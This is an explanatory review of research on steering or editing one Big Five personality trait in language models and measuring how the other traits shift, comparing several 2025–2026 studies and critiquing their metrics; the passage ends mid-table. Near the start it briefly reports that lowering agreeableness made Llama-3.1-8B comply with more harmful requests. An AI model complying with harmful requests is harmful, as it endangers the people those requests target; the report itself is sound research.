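# When one Big Five trait is edited in a language model, which other traits move with it?

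## What a single-trait edit is and how changes in other traits are measured

People readily describe the way large language models write in human terms, such as chatty or anxious. Researchers who study this often use the Big Five, the five broad dimensions psychologists use to describe human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (OCEAN). A single-trait edit alters a model's inner workings to push one of these traits up or down. The trait it aims at is the target trait, and the other four are off-target traits. Off-target traits often shift too, which papers call bleed, leakage or interference. Co-movement is a more neutral term for any change in an off-target trait that the edit causes.

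Side effects on other traits can matter in practice. In *Persona Cartography* (2026), a study of edits to all five traits, lowering neuroticism reduced the frustrated outbursts that Google's Gemma-3-27B produces when a puzzle has no solution. Lowering agreeableness in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B made the model comply with more harmful requests. Anyone who edits extraversion, for example, therefore has a reason to check whether agreeableness also fell.

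### The five traits, and how they go together in people

Several of the examples below come from two recent projects that described the traits explicitly for a model. *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models make decisions in character, provides the behaviours for neuroticism and high conscientiousness. *PERSONA* (2026), a steering method, provides those for openness and low conscientiousness.

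| Trait | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Tries an unconventional approach to a problem | Keeps to the established method |
| Conscientiousness | Keeps exhaustive task lists and corrects small formatting slips | Improvises with very little planning |
| Extraversion | Starts conversations and enjoys a crowd | Stays quiet until a person is familiar |
| Agreeableness | Trusts other people and helps them | Meets other people with mistrust or hostility |
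| Neuroticism | Treats a minor setback as a catastrophe | Stays calm under pressure |

Psychologists often turn the last trait round and speak of emotional stability, so that a fall in neuroticism is a rise in emotional stability.

The five traits are correlated in people. In 1997 the psychologist John Digman analysed the trait correlations from 14 studies and found that the traits fell into two groups. DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins (2002), in *Higher-order factors of the Big Five predict conformity*, found the same two groups in a sample of 245 students and another of 222 people from the Toronto area. They proposed the names Stability, for emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and Plasticity, for extraversion and openness. These two groups make up the "Big Two" model.

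The correlations behind this model are modest. Agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated at 0.47 among the students and 0.36 in the community sample, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. Extraversion and openness correlated at 0.21 and 0.42 in the same two samples. The groups of traits also overlap. On the same adjective scale, extraversion in the student sample correlated slightly more with emotional stability (0.27) than with openness. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality*, a reanalysis of Digman's 14 data sets, found that two factors fitted badly or gave impossible solutions in almost all of them. But *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency* (Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes a meta-analysis of 212 correlation matrices in which the best-fitting model contained Stability and Plasticity, with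 one general factor of socially desirable personality above them.

The correlations between traits in people are only a first guess at which traits might move together in a language model. A correlation across people shows which traits tend to occur in the same person, whereas an edit changes one trait in one model, and any changes in the other traits are effects of that edit.

### Steering the activations

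A language model converts text into numbers. At each of its layers, every word or fragment of a word has a long list of numbers attached to it, its activations, and the later layers transform these into a prediction of what comes next. Activation steering adds a second list of the same length, the steering vector, while the model generates text:

h ← h + αv

Here h stands for the activations at the chosen layer, v for the steering vector and α for the strength of the edit. A negative α steers the model away from the trait. The model's parameters don't change, so the edit ends when the vector is no longer added.

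The vector comes from a comparison of high-trait text with low-trait text. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, worked with 1,000 short first-person statements for each trait, 500 from a portrayal of somebody high in it and 500 from a portrayal of the opposite. "I like to see the best in others" is an agreeable one. They fed each statement to the model as though it were the model's own reply to a request to describe itself, and recorded the activations. Averaging over each set gives two points, μ_high and μ_low, and the vector is half the step from one to the other:

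v = (μ_high − μ_low) / 2

The halving only sets the scale of α. At α = 1, the push equals the distance from the midpoint to the average high-trait statement, so a given α means roughly the same thing at every layer. Blas and colleagues then raised α one step at a time until the replies stopped being fluent, and kept the last value before that.

Other methods compute a trait's direction differently. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) runs the same inputs under a high-trait prompt and a low-trait prompt, takes the difference between the mean activations, and scales it to length 1. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, estimate a direction at every layer from text labeled high or low in the trait, then combine these into one weighted direction per trait.

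The subtraction doesn't isolate the trait, though, because the vector includes every average difference between the two sets of text. If the extravert's statements are also warmer than the introvert's, v contains some warmth, and steering with it will probably raise agreeableness because of the text rather than the model.

### Editing the weights

The second family of edits changes the parameters themselves, the billions of learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. The formula has the same shape:

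θ' = θ + αφ

θ is the full set of original weights, φ a difference in weights that shifts one trait, and θ' the edited model. One way to get φ is to fine-tune, which means to train the model further on text that shows the trait, and then to subtract. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, do exactly this: the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones give a vector that they can merge back into a model.

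An adapter is another source of φ and takes less compute to train. In the common LoRA type (low-rank adaptation), the researcher freezes the model and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside each large weight matrix. Their product, ΔW = BA, is the change to that matrix, and all these changes together serve as φ. *Persona Cartography* trained its adapters in two stages. First, a teacher model wrote pairs of replies, one that matched the desired trait level and one that went against it, and training pushed the smaller model towards the first. The model was then trained on text in which it reflected on itself in character. Each fully tested model has ten adapters, an amplifier and a suppressor for every trait. Multiplying all of an adapter's ΔW matrices by 2 doubles the edit in weight space, multiplying them by −1 inverts it, and adding the ΔW matrices of two adapters combines their edits.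 An inverted amplifier and a trained suppressor are different edits, even where they have similar effects.

Weight differences also offer a way to compare traits. *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* (2026) plots one point for each trait level, representing the adapted model's weights minus those of its base model. Low neuroticism landed near high openness, which suggests the two may be related. However, the plot reduces a high-dimensional space to two dimensions, and closeness on it does not measure what either model writes.

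An instruction in the prompt, such as "answer as an outgoing person", can shift the same traits without directly editing activations or weights. Handa, Wu and colleagues compare prompting with fine-tuning and steering in *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*.

### Three ways of scoring a model

The oldest tool is the questionnaire. Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, gave the early models BERT and GPT-2 a standard 50-item test, with ten items per trait. The model had to insert *never*, *rarely*, *sometimes*, *often* or *always* into each statement, such as "I am the life of the party", and its choice counted for 1 to 5 points. Newer work uses longer tests of the same kind, such as a 120-item test that Blas and colleagues adapted. Scoring is simple and doesn't require a separate rater,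 but it measures how the model describes itself, which may differ from how it writes when helping someone with a task such as a spreadsheet.

Forced-choice scenarios come somewhat closer to measuring behaviour. Each describes a situation, and the model picks from fixed answers. TRAIT, the multiple-choice test that *Persona Cartography* uses, belongs to a collection of 8,000 scenarios covering the Big Five and three darker traits. The argument for scenarios is that chatbots tend to answer abstract questions evasively. In *UPLex*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) contrast a direct question about openness, whether the model is "a risk-taker and unconventional person", with an indirect one, in which a partner suggests starting a YouTube channel about the model's hobbies. They argue that a model that would deflect the first question will usually engage with the second.

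A scenario can also end in an open question. In nearly all the work on trait edits, an LLM judge, which is a second language model, then reads the reply and scores it for each trait. In one scenario from Blas and colleagues, children are throwing rocks at a small tied-up dog, and the model must write what it would do. GPT-5.1 scored such replies from 1 to 5 when the team compared its steering methods. Li and colleagues used Llama2-13b-chat as the judge and, as a check, asked ten volunteers to rate 40 question-and-answer pairs for each trait. *Persona Cartography* uses a judge that scores from −4 to 4 and was calibrated against a panel with human validation.

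Some studies combine an inventory with a judge model. Bhandari and colleagues asked the model the questions of a standard inventory as an interview, let it answer in its own words and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 1 to 5. An "inventory score" may therefore be either an option the model selected or a judge's rating of its written answer, depending on the paper.

### The cross-trait matrix and the co-movement ratio

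Measuring co-movement requires scoring all five traits after every edit. The changes in score can be arranged in a cross-trait matrix, with a row for each edited trait and a column for each measured trait. The diagonal shows whether the edits worked, and the 20 cells off the diagonal show the co-movement. Unlike a table of correlations between human traits, this matrix need not be symmetric. For example, an edit to extraversion might raise agreeableness even if an edit to agreeableness leaves extraversion unchanged.

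Here is one row of such a matrix, with invented numbers on a 1–5 scale. The changes are relative to the unedited model.

| Edit (invented) | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion amplifier | 0.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 |

The co-movement ratio divides the change in an off-target trait by the change in the target trait and keeps the sign. For agreeableness it is +1.0 / +2.0 = +0.50, so agreeableness moved half as far as extraversion in the same direction. For neuroticism it is −0.5 / +2.0 = −0.25, so neuroticism moved a quarter as far in the opposite direction. An edit that lowered extraversion by 2.0 and agreeableness by 1.0 would also have a ratio of +0.50, so upward and downward edits can be compared. The ratio is unreliable when the target trait barely changes. If extraversion had risen by 0.1 and agreeableness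 by 0.3, the ratio would be +3.0, and most of that could be noise.

Ratios also depend on where the unedited model starts. On the judge's scale in *Persona Cartography*, unedited Llama-3.1-8B scores 2 for openness, with 2 points of room above and 6 below, so an openness amplifier reaches the ceiling early. If other traits keep rising after openness stops, the ratio overstates how strongly they follow it. When openness is the off-target trait, the same ceiling hides how far it moves with the edited trait.

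Many papers push the trait up, push it down, and report the difference between the two edited versions (the high-minus-low contrast), without comparing either version with the unedited model. Bhandari and colleagues report this contrast in their main results, though they also ran the model without steering. The contrast gives bigger numbers (up to 4 points on a 1–5 scale), and it merges two edits that may behave differently. Suppose the invented amplifier, which raises extraversion by 2.0 and agreeableness by 1.0, has a matching suppressor that lowers extraversion by 1.0 and leaves agreeableness unchanged. The contrast is then 3.0 for extraversion and 1.0 for agreeableness, a ratio of +0.33, although the amplifier's own ratio is +0.50 and the suppressor's is 0. If both edits raise agreeableness by the same amount, the contrast for agreeableness is zero even though both edits changed it.

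Cancelling what the two versions share is still useful, because editing can disturb a model whatever the direction of the edit, and subtraction removes the disturbance common to both. *Persona Cartography* includes a control adapter trained with an instruction to vary on none of the five traits. This adapter still changed how often Llama-3.1-8B apologised for mistakes it had not made, by almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. Comparing an edited version with the unedited model would include that kind of effect in the measured effect of the trait edit.

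### Why a correlation is not a ratio

Some papers report correlations between traits, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, not how steep that line is. In another invented example, a researcher raises the steering strength in four equal steps. Each step raises the target trait by 0.50 and an off-target trait by 0.0125, so the target goes from 3.00 to 5.00 and the off-target trait from 3.00 to 3.05. Their correlation is 1, but the co-movement ratio is only 0.05 / 2.00 = 0.025, and no reader of the model's replies would notice the off-target change. The slope can be calculated by multiplying the correlation by the standard deviation of the off-target scores and dividing by the standard deviation of the target scores.

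In real data too, a high correlation can accompany a small change in the trait score. Li and colleagues change a model's style by adjusting the probabilities of individual words, which is neither steering nor a weight edit. They varied the strength of the adjustment from −1 to 1 in six models and correlated it with the average trait score. Llama2-7b-chat had the highest correlation of the six, 0.991, but its score moved the least, from 4.286 to 4.558. Baichuan2-7B-Chat had a correlation of 0.983, and its score moved almost three times as far, from 3.584 to 4.336.

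The leakage score in Blas and colleagues is an average of Pearson correlations, although they describe it as the average movement of the other traits per unit of steering in the target, which would make it an average co-movement ratio without the signs. Gemma-3-12B's score of 0.7 therefore does not mean that its other traits moved 0.7 points for each point of the target. The team also kept only those series that followed a roughly straight line as α grew (an R² of at least 0.75). Any two such series must correlate at 0.5 or more in absolute size, however little either of them moved. The signs of the correlations still indicate which traits rise and fall together, but their size is a poor measure of how far those traits move.

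Researchers disagree about how to interpret these measurements. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the traits move together, along something like a broad social axis, while others regard the side effects of a single-trait edit as minor.

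## The case that steering one trait moves the whole profile

The main evidence that traits move together comes from a July 2026 steering study by Bhandari and colleagues. In eight of ten tests, some other trait moved at least as far as the one they were trying to change. They found this in models from two families, and it persisted when they removed the geometric overlap between the trait vectors. They propose a social axis along which openness, agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion rise together while neuroticism falls.

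### The experiment

The vectors come from machine-written conversations. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 846,304 Facebook posts, each paired with its author's Big Five scores, to get one text generator per trait. The generators then produced pairs of replies in 10,000 everyday social scenarios, one high in the trait and one low.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, turned this text into steering vectors, using 5,000 high and 5,000 low examples per trait. Their method adds the vector at two layers. One is fixed for each trait and gets 80% of the weight, and the program picks the other for each prompt. They looked for the greatest steering strength that kept average fluency at 3.5 or above on a 5-point scale, so these are strong edits.

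The 2026 study uses the same method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. The interview questions come from the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire. Each model answered them with no steering, with the vector added, and with the vector subtracted. GPT-4o-mini gave ratings from 1 to 5, and the results below are the high-minus-low differences in those ratings.

| Edited trait | Llama: target trait | Llama: largest off-target change | Ministral: target trait | Ministral: largest off-target change |
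|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 3.3 | +3.3 (agreeableness) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.2 | −2.0 (neuroticism) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.1 | +3.3 (agreeableness) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | +2.8 (conscientiousness) | 2.7 | −3.3 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 0.7 | −1.2 (extraversion) |

The largest off-target change is bigger than the change in the target trait in five of the ten cases and equal to it in three. Only the agreeableness edit on Llama and the conscientiousness edit on Ministral moved their target trait more than any other. These are big effects, but the table gives the largest of four off-target changes in each case, so it overstates the typical one.

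### Two full matrices

The study's appendix gives full 25-cell matrices only for five modified sets of vectors (C1 to C5), not for the unmodified vectors (C0). The two matrices below come from C5, in which the five vectors have no linear overlap. If overlap between the vectors were the only cause of co-movement, the off-diagonal cells here would be close to zero.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, C5:

| Edited trait | Openness | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
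|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **2.90** | 2.70 | 3.00 | 1.90 | −3.00 |
| Agreeableness | 2.89 | **3.67** | 2.44 | 2.78 | −3.11 |
| Extraversion | 1.88 | 1.25 | **3.00** | −0.38 | −2.50 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.44 | 2.56 | −1.11 | **2.89** | −2.00 |
| Neuroticism | −1.38 | −3.13 | −1.63 | −2.50 | **3.25** |

The openness and agreeableness rows fit the bundle best. Each edit raises the three other socially desirable traits by 1.90 to 3.00 points and lowers neuroticism by about 3. The neuroticism row shows nearly the opposite pattern. Raising neuroticism by 3.25 points lowers agreeableness by 3.13, a co-movement ratio of −0.96, and conscientiousness by 2.50.

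In the other two rows, steering towards conscientiousness makes Llama more agreeable and less neurotic but also less extraverted. Steering towards extraversion lowers neuroticism by 2.50 and hardly changes conscientiousness. A single social axis can't produce that pattern, because it would make extraversion and conscientiousness rise together.

Ministral-8B-Instruct, C5:

| Edited trait | Openness | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
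|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **3.10** | 2.80 | 2.70 | 2.30 | −2.50 |
| Agreeableness | 2.00 | **2.78** | 2.22 | 0.56 | −2.33 |
| Extraversion | 2.38 | 3.00 | **3.25** | 2.13 | −1.63 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.11 | 2.00 | 0.67 | **2.44** | −1.56 |
| Neuroticism | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.13 | −0.88 | **−0.13** |

In C5, the extraversion edit raises conscientiousness by 2.13 on Ministral but lowers it by 0.38 on Llama. In all five modified conditions, the edit moves the two traits in the same direction on Ministral and in opposite directions on Llama. Excluding the neuroticism edit, the off-target changes have the same sign on both models in 14 of 16 cells, and both exceptions are between extraversion and conscientiousness.

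Off-target and target traits also moved by similar amounts on average. Ignoring signs, an off-target trait on Llama moved 2.18 points and a target trait 3.14, so off-target traits moved 69% as far. The figure for Ministral is also 69% if the neuroticism edit is excluded. However, the effect between two traits can be much stronger in one direction. On Ministral, the conscientiousness edit raises agreeableness with a ratio of 0.82, but the agreeableness edit raises conscientiousness with a ratio of only 0.20.

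The neuroticism edit didn't work on Ministral. The target contrast is −0.13, and every other trait falls a little, so ratios for this row are meaningless. In the earlier paper, unedited Ministral already scored 1.0 for neuroticism, the bottom of the scale, and steering upwards raised it only to 2.0. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the model's training and alignment are responsible. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) similarly hypothesises that instruction tuning strongly optimises models for low neuroticism and high agreeableness.

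But a score at the floor explains only why neuroticism can't fall. Llama started at 1.6 and still reached 4.0. Ministral can evidently write text that the judge rates as neurotic, because with the unmodified vectors, its agreeableness edit had a neuroticism contrast of −3.3. No score goes below 1, so the version steered *away* from agreeableness must have scored about 4.3 or more for neuroticism. The problem seems to be the neuroticism vector, or the questions behind that row, rather than an inability to sound anxious.

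### Overlap between the vectors

One possible reason the traits move together is that their vectors point in similar directions. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the five trait vectors, which finds the few directions that account for most of the differences among them. Three components covered 96% of the variance on Llama, Ministral-8B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and 93% on Qwen-14B. The researchers describe this as a shared low-rank subspace for personality.

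The five vectors share some structure, since three components capture about 95% of their variance, but three components would capture 75% even if the vectors were equally long and at right angles to one another. Five vectors span at most five dimensions, and a standard principal component analysis subtracts their mean, which leaves at most four.

Their table of cosines is easier to interpret. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Neuroticism has negative cosines with all four other traits, from −0.41 with conscientiousness to −0.55 with agreeableness. The highest cosine is 0.68, between openness and extraversion. Extraversion and conscientiousness, the pair for which the two models give conflicting results, are almost perpendicular at 0.04.

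Some of this overlap probably comes from the training text. A generator trained on posts by agreeable people also learns the other traits those people tend to have, because the labels don't hold the other four traits constant. Li and colleagues' sample replies from *BIG5-CHAT* show this mixture. In one scenario, a friend has helped the speaker out of a tough spot. The low-neuroticism reply calls him "a true friend" and suggests coffee, which is also warm and sociable. The low-extraversion reply ends with "I don't want to be a burden", which sounds anxious.

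### Making the vectors perpendicular

Orthogonalisation tests whether overlap is to blame. The basic step subtracts from one vector the part that lies along another:

d_i ← d_i − (d_i · d_j) d_j

Bhandari and colleagues tried five versions. The figures in this table are for Llama. "Signal kept" appears to be the cosine between a trait's vector before and after the change.

| Condition | What it does | Largest overlap left | Signal kept |
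|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Adjusts all five vectors together, with a setting meant to keep some overlap | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| C2 | Works through the vectors one by one, so the order matters | below 10⁻⁸ | −1.00 to 0.63 |
| C3 | Removes only overlaps above 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
| C4 | Halves overlaps above 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| C5 | Adjusts all five together until no overlap is left | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.83 to 0.94 |

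C1 was meant to be a softer version of C5, but the two have the same diagnostics, which suggests that C1's softening parameter was close to zero. The two conditions therefore work as a rough repeat of the same experiment. On Ministral, no cell of their matrices differs by more than 0.33 points, so contrasts of 2 or 3 points are well outside the run-to-run noise.

Other traits still moved when one was steered. With the unmodified vectors, the largest off-target change averaged 1.02 times the target change, excluding neuroticism on Ministral. In C5 it averaged 0.89 times. Bhandari and colleagues take this as evidence that traits with geometrically independent vectors can still change together in behaviour, and they reject the hypothesis that the traits are separate directions in any sense that matters for behaviour.

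The result is weaker than that conclusion, because C5 makes the new vectors perpendicular to *each other*, not to the old ones. Put the five original vectors in the rows of a matrix D, and their cosines in G = DDᵀ. C5 computes

D' = G^(−1/2) D, so that D'Dᵀ = G^(1/2)

The second equation gives the cosines between the new and old vectors, which aren't zero. The squares in each row of G^(1/2) add up to 1, so if a trait's new vector has cosine r with its old one, its squared cosines with the other four old vectors sum to 1 − r². For the reported values of r, the typical cosine with each of those four is 0.17 to 0.28, compared with a typical overlap of about 0.42 in the earlier paper's table. A C5 edit to agreeableness still pushes the model some way along the old anti-neuroticism direction, so neuroticism should fall.

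C2 is the stricter test because it works through the vectors in order, making each one perpendicular to all the original vectors before it. Co-movement did shrink. On Llama, off-target traits changed by an average of 1.61 points, compared with 2.18 to 2.27 in C3, C4 and C5, while target traits moved about as far as before. On Ministral, again without the neuroticism edit, the average off-target change was 1.70 points, compared with 1.99 in C5.

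C2 also went wrong on Llama. Steering towards conscientiousness lowered conscientiousness by 3.00 points, and steering towards extraversion lowered extraversion by 3.13. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of the steps, which they think destroyed the meaning of the vectors. But the software may have simply reversed a vector's sign. A kept signal of −1.00 means that one vector came out pointing exactly backwards. The subtraction step can't do this, but standard software for this calculation (QR decomposition) often does, because the sign is arbitrary. If the conscientiousness vector was only flipped, its results are the cleanest in the study for three of the four other traits, with openness, agreeableness and neuroticism each moving by 0.22 points or less. Extraversion moved by 2.33 points, still in the opposite direction to conscientiousness.

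The vectors also may not have stayed perpendicular after orthogonalisation. The steering method projects each vector onto the shared subspace before adding it, and the 2026 study held that subspace fixed across conditions. If the projection came last and kept only three components, the five vectors could not all remain perpendicular, and overlap would return at a typical cosine of about 0.41, practically the original level. The published description doesn't make clear the order of the steps or the number of components.

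Even perfectly perpendicular vectors could have similar effects, though. Adding a vector v to the activations at strength α changes the output by about αJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the output is to each activation. Any part of v that J maps to zero has almost no effect, so two perpendicular vectors can share the part that changes the output and differ only in parts that don't. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make this argument formally in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* and test it on two models and five attributes, including agreeableness. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two ways of extracting an agreeableness vector gave vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.33, yet the outputs differed by only 0.07 standard deviations. Similar outputs could also mean that neither vector did much, so the algebra is more convincing than the experiment.

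Other teams find different geometry. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports nearly perpendicular Big Five vectors across three model families. It also found that orthogonalising trait vectors made a negligible difference to behaviour, as one would expect for the Big Five, whose vectors had little overlap to remove. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) likewise contrasts the overlap that Bhandari and colleagues found with work that combines trait vectors on the basis that they are roughly perpendicular. However, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, report destructive interference when they add several simple trait vectors at once. This is a related but separate problem, since vectors can interfere with each other in combination even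 if each has few side effects alone.

Orthogonalisation also seems to reduce fluency. On Llama, the fluency score for the extraversion edit fell from 4.9 to 3.8 in the high version and from 4.3 to 3.6 in the low version. For openness, the scores fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 and from 3.8 to about 2.8 in C3 to C5. However, the scores from before orthogonalisation come from the earlier paper, where the openness edit on the same model was much weaker, with a contrast of 1.2 rather than 3.1, so some of the loss for openness may come from stronger steering. The comparison is fairer for extraversion because those edits were about equally strong in both papers.

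### What the off-target scores rest on

Nearly every number in the matrices is a multiple of one divided by the number of questionnaire items for the edited trait. The scoring guide *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* lists ten items for openness, nine for conscientiousness, eight for extraversion, nine for agreeableness and eight for neuroticism. In the Llama matrix above, every number in the openness row is a multiple of one tenth, every number in the conscientiousness row is a multiple of one ninth (1.44 is 13/9), and every number in the extraversion row is a multiple of one eighth (1.88 is 15/8). Across both models and all five modified conditions, 247 of 250 cells fit this pattern. The other three are in conscientiousness rows and fit eighths, as they would if one of the nine answers had no usable rating.

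The denominators vary by row, according to which trait was edited. If the model had answered each trait's own questions, they would vary by column, and every score under openness would be in tenths. The most likely explanation is that, after an edit to conscientiousness, the model answered only the nine conscientiousness questions, and the judge rated those nine answers for all five traits. The judge prompt in the earlier paper would allow this, because it takes one question, one answer and the name of any trait. Bhandari and colleagues don't specify which questions they used for the off-target scores, so this is an inference from the arithmetic.

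An answer about finishing one's work contains little direct evidence about kindness to strangers, so a judge that has to score kindness anyway may rely on the answer's general tone. Each row of the matrices also rests on eight to ten answers per version, and the rows cover different subjects. The model steered for agreeableness was not asked about its work habits. If it had been, the edit might have raised conscientiousness much more, or much less, than the matrices show.

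The tone itself can change a lot, mostly when the trait is steered in one direction. The openness edit on Llama had a neuroticism contrast of −3.5. Since the lowest possible score is 1, the version steered away from openness must have scored at least 4.5 for neuroticism. In the earlier paper, unedited Llama scored 1.6 on neuroticism questions. If it started near that on openness questions, making it more open lowered neuroticism by about 0.6 at most, and making it less open raised neuroticism by about 2.9 or more. In that case, the edit's main side effect was that lowering openness produced distress, and "raising openness lowers neuroticism" is a misleading summary.

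A sample from the earlier paper shows what such text looks like. When the model is steered away from conscientiousness and asked how it would tackle an essay, its answer begins with plans to wing it, copy something or play video games, as the edit intended. The wording then becomes halting, with claims that everyone fails and complaints that its brain hurts. A judge could reasonably rate this text as neurotic and disagreeable, but the cause may be steering strong enough to degrade the writing rather than a link between conscientiousness and calm.

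The fluency scores fit that reading. In the earlier paper, for all five traits on both models, the version steered toward the socially undesirable end (low openness, conscientiousness, extraversion or agreeableness, or high neuroticism) was less fluent than the version steered the other way. A general decline into broken, unhappy text would raise neuroticism and lower the other four scores whichever trait the vector came from. This could explain most of the pattern in the matrices, but not all of it, because on Llama the introverted version was less fluent than the extraverted one yet scored slightly higher for conscientiousness.

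## The case that side effects of steering are small and predictable

*PERSONA* (ICLR 2026) argues that traits are close to independent directions inside the model, and that the remaining side effects are small and simply add up when edits are combined. It puts the side effect of one edit at 18% and describes another as negligible. In the matrices from Bhandari and colleagues, by contrast, off-target traits moved about two thirds as far as the target.

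### Ten vectors at one layer

*PERSONA* gives each pole of each trait its own vector and its own score from 0 to 100. The ten poles are inventive and consistent (openness), dependable and careless (conscientiousness), outgoing and solitary (extraversion), compassionate and self-interested (agreeableness), and nervous and calm (neuroticism).

The extraction method comes from Anthropic's *persona vectors*, an automated pipeline that turns a description of a trait into a vector. For each pole, a language model writes 40 questions, a scoring guide and five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions to a model). Each pair has one instruction to show the trait and one to avoid it. For the consistent pole, these are instructions to favor traditional, established methods or novel, unconventional ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the other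 half are kept for testing. The vector is the difference in mean activations between the two sets of replies. Only the instruction differs between the sets, which avoids one source of overlap in the BIG5-CHAT text.

The researchers compared five layers and chose layer 20, where the vectors had the strongest effect on their own poles. GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies. The unedited model has the same scores in the cross-trait tests as in the single-trait ones (such as 2.8 for carelessness), which suggests that each trait was scored on its own questions. If so, these off-target scores are better grounded than those in the opposing matrices.

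### Three cross-trait tests

To test whether agreeableness affects extraversion, the researchers held the outgoing vector at α = 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to +2. At layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. Four neighbouring layers gave similar results. Compared with scores when the compassionate vector was off, extraversion never moved by more than 1.2 points, while agreeableness moved by roughly 5 to 7. The researchers estimated that each unit of α changed agreeableness by an average of 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6, a co-movement ratio of about 0.11.

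They then steered with the nervous vector alone and scored carelessness, because the two vectors overlap (cosine 0.60). At α = 2, nervousness rose by 83.8 points, from 13.0 to 96.8, and carelessness rose by 15.4, from 2.8 to 18.2, which is 18% of the rise in nervousness. This is the most impressive of the three results because the edit is as strong as those in the opposing matrices. On a 1–5 scale, neuroticism would rise by about 3.4 points, with a side effect of 0.6. In the C5 matrix for Llama, a similar edit lowered conscientiousness by 2.50.

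The last test combines two vectors, each at α = 1:

| Steering | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive vector | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous vector | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both vectors | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Applied separately, the inventive vector raises the carelessness score by 0.7 points and the nervous vector raises it by 7.7. Adding both increases to the starting score of 2.8 gives 11.2, which is exactly the score when both vectors are applied together.

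The table also contains strong evidence that the traits are separate, although the researchers built it for another purpose. The nervous vector more than triples nervousness but leaves inventiveness almost unchanged at 63.1, a score with plenty of room to rise or fall. In the C5 matrix for Llama, by contrast, openness fell by 0.42 points for each point of neuroticism.

### What additivity would allow

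If side effects add up, a developer can measure each vector once and calculate what any combination will do. Put the effects per unit of steering in a cross-trait matrix M and the strengths of the vectors in a list α. The predicted changes in the five scores are then

Δs = Mᵀα

The developer can also solve this equation for α to find the mix of vectors that produces a desired profile. For example, to get a nervous but careful character, the developer could add the nervous vector and subtract a little of the careless one.

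Even large side effects would be manageable if they added up reliably, unless the rows of M were so similar that separating two traits took very strong steering in opposite directions.

But the evidence for additivity is thin. For small pushes along two vectors u and v, any smooth score s is approximately additive:

s(h + αu + βv) ≈ s(h) + α(∇s · u) + β(∇s · v)

Here ∇s is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each activation changes. Departures from additivity show up when both pushes have large effects, but in the carelessness test one of the effects was only 0.7 points. If the inventive vector had contributed nothing, the prediction would have been 10.5 instead of 11.2. *PERSONA* reports scores for all ten vectors at layer 20 and α = 1 in two tables, which differ by up to 1.9 points. The scores therefore aren't precise enough to tell the two predictions apart, and the exact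 match is partly luck.

In another pair of results from the paper, the effects of two steering vectors are not additive. With no other steering, the compassionate vector at α = −1 lowers agreeableness by 19.0 points, from 90.8 to 71.8. With the outgoing vector on, the same edit lowers it by only 5.7, from 91.0 to 85.3. The outgoing vector alone changes agreeableness by 0.2, so adding the two effects gives a predicted score of 72.0, more than 13 points too low. Perhaps outgoing replies sound friendly enough to hide some of the lost compassion.

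*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* examines a related assumption, that the vector for a combination of traits is the sum of the single-trait vectors. It uses eight thinking styles from Carl Jung's typology instead of the Big Five. The researchers took fictional characters who scored high or low on two styles together, extracted a joint vector of length 1, and tried to rebuild it from the two single-style vectors. The part they couldn't rebuild had an average length of 0.38 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 on Qwen3-8B and 0.19 on Gemma-3-4B. Measured by squared length, the single-style vectors account for roughly 85% or more of the joint one, though the researchers call the residual substantial. This supports the assumption that the vectors are approximately additive, but it doesn't establish that their effects are, because the researchers didn't steer with the rebuilt vectors.

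### How much the tests cover

The dedicated tests measure side effects for two pairs of traits. Other numbers in the paper fill in a few more cells of the cross-trait matrix:

| Vector and strength | Change in its own score | Off-target score | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
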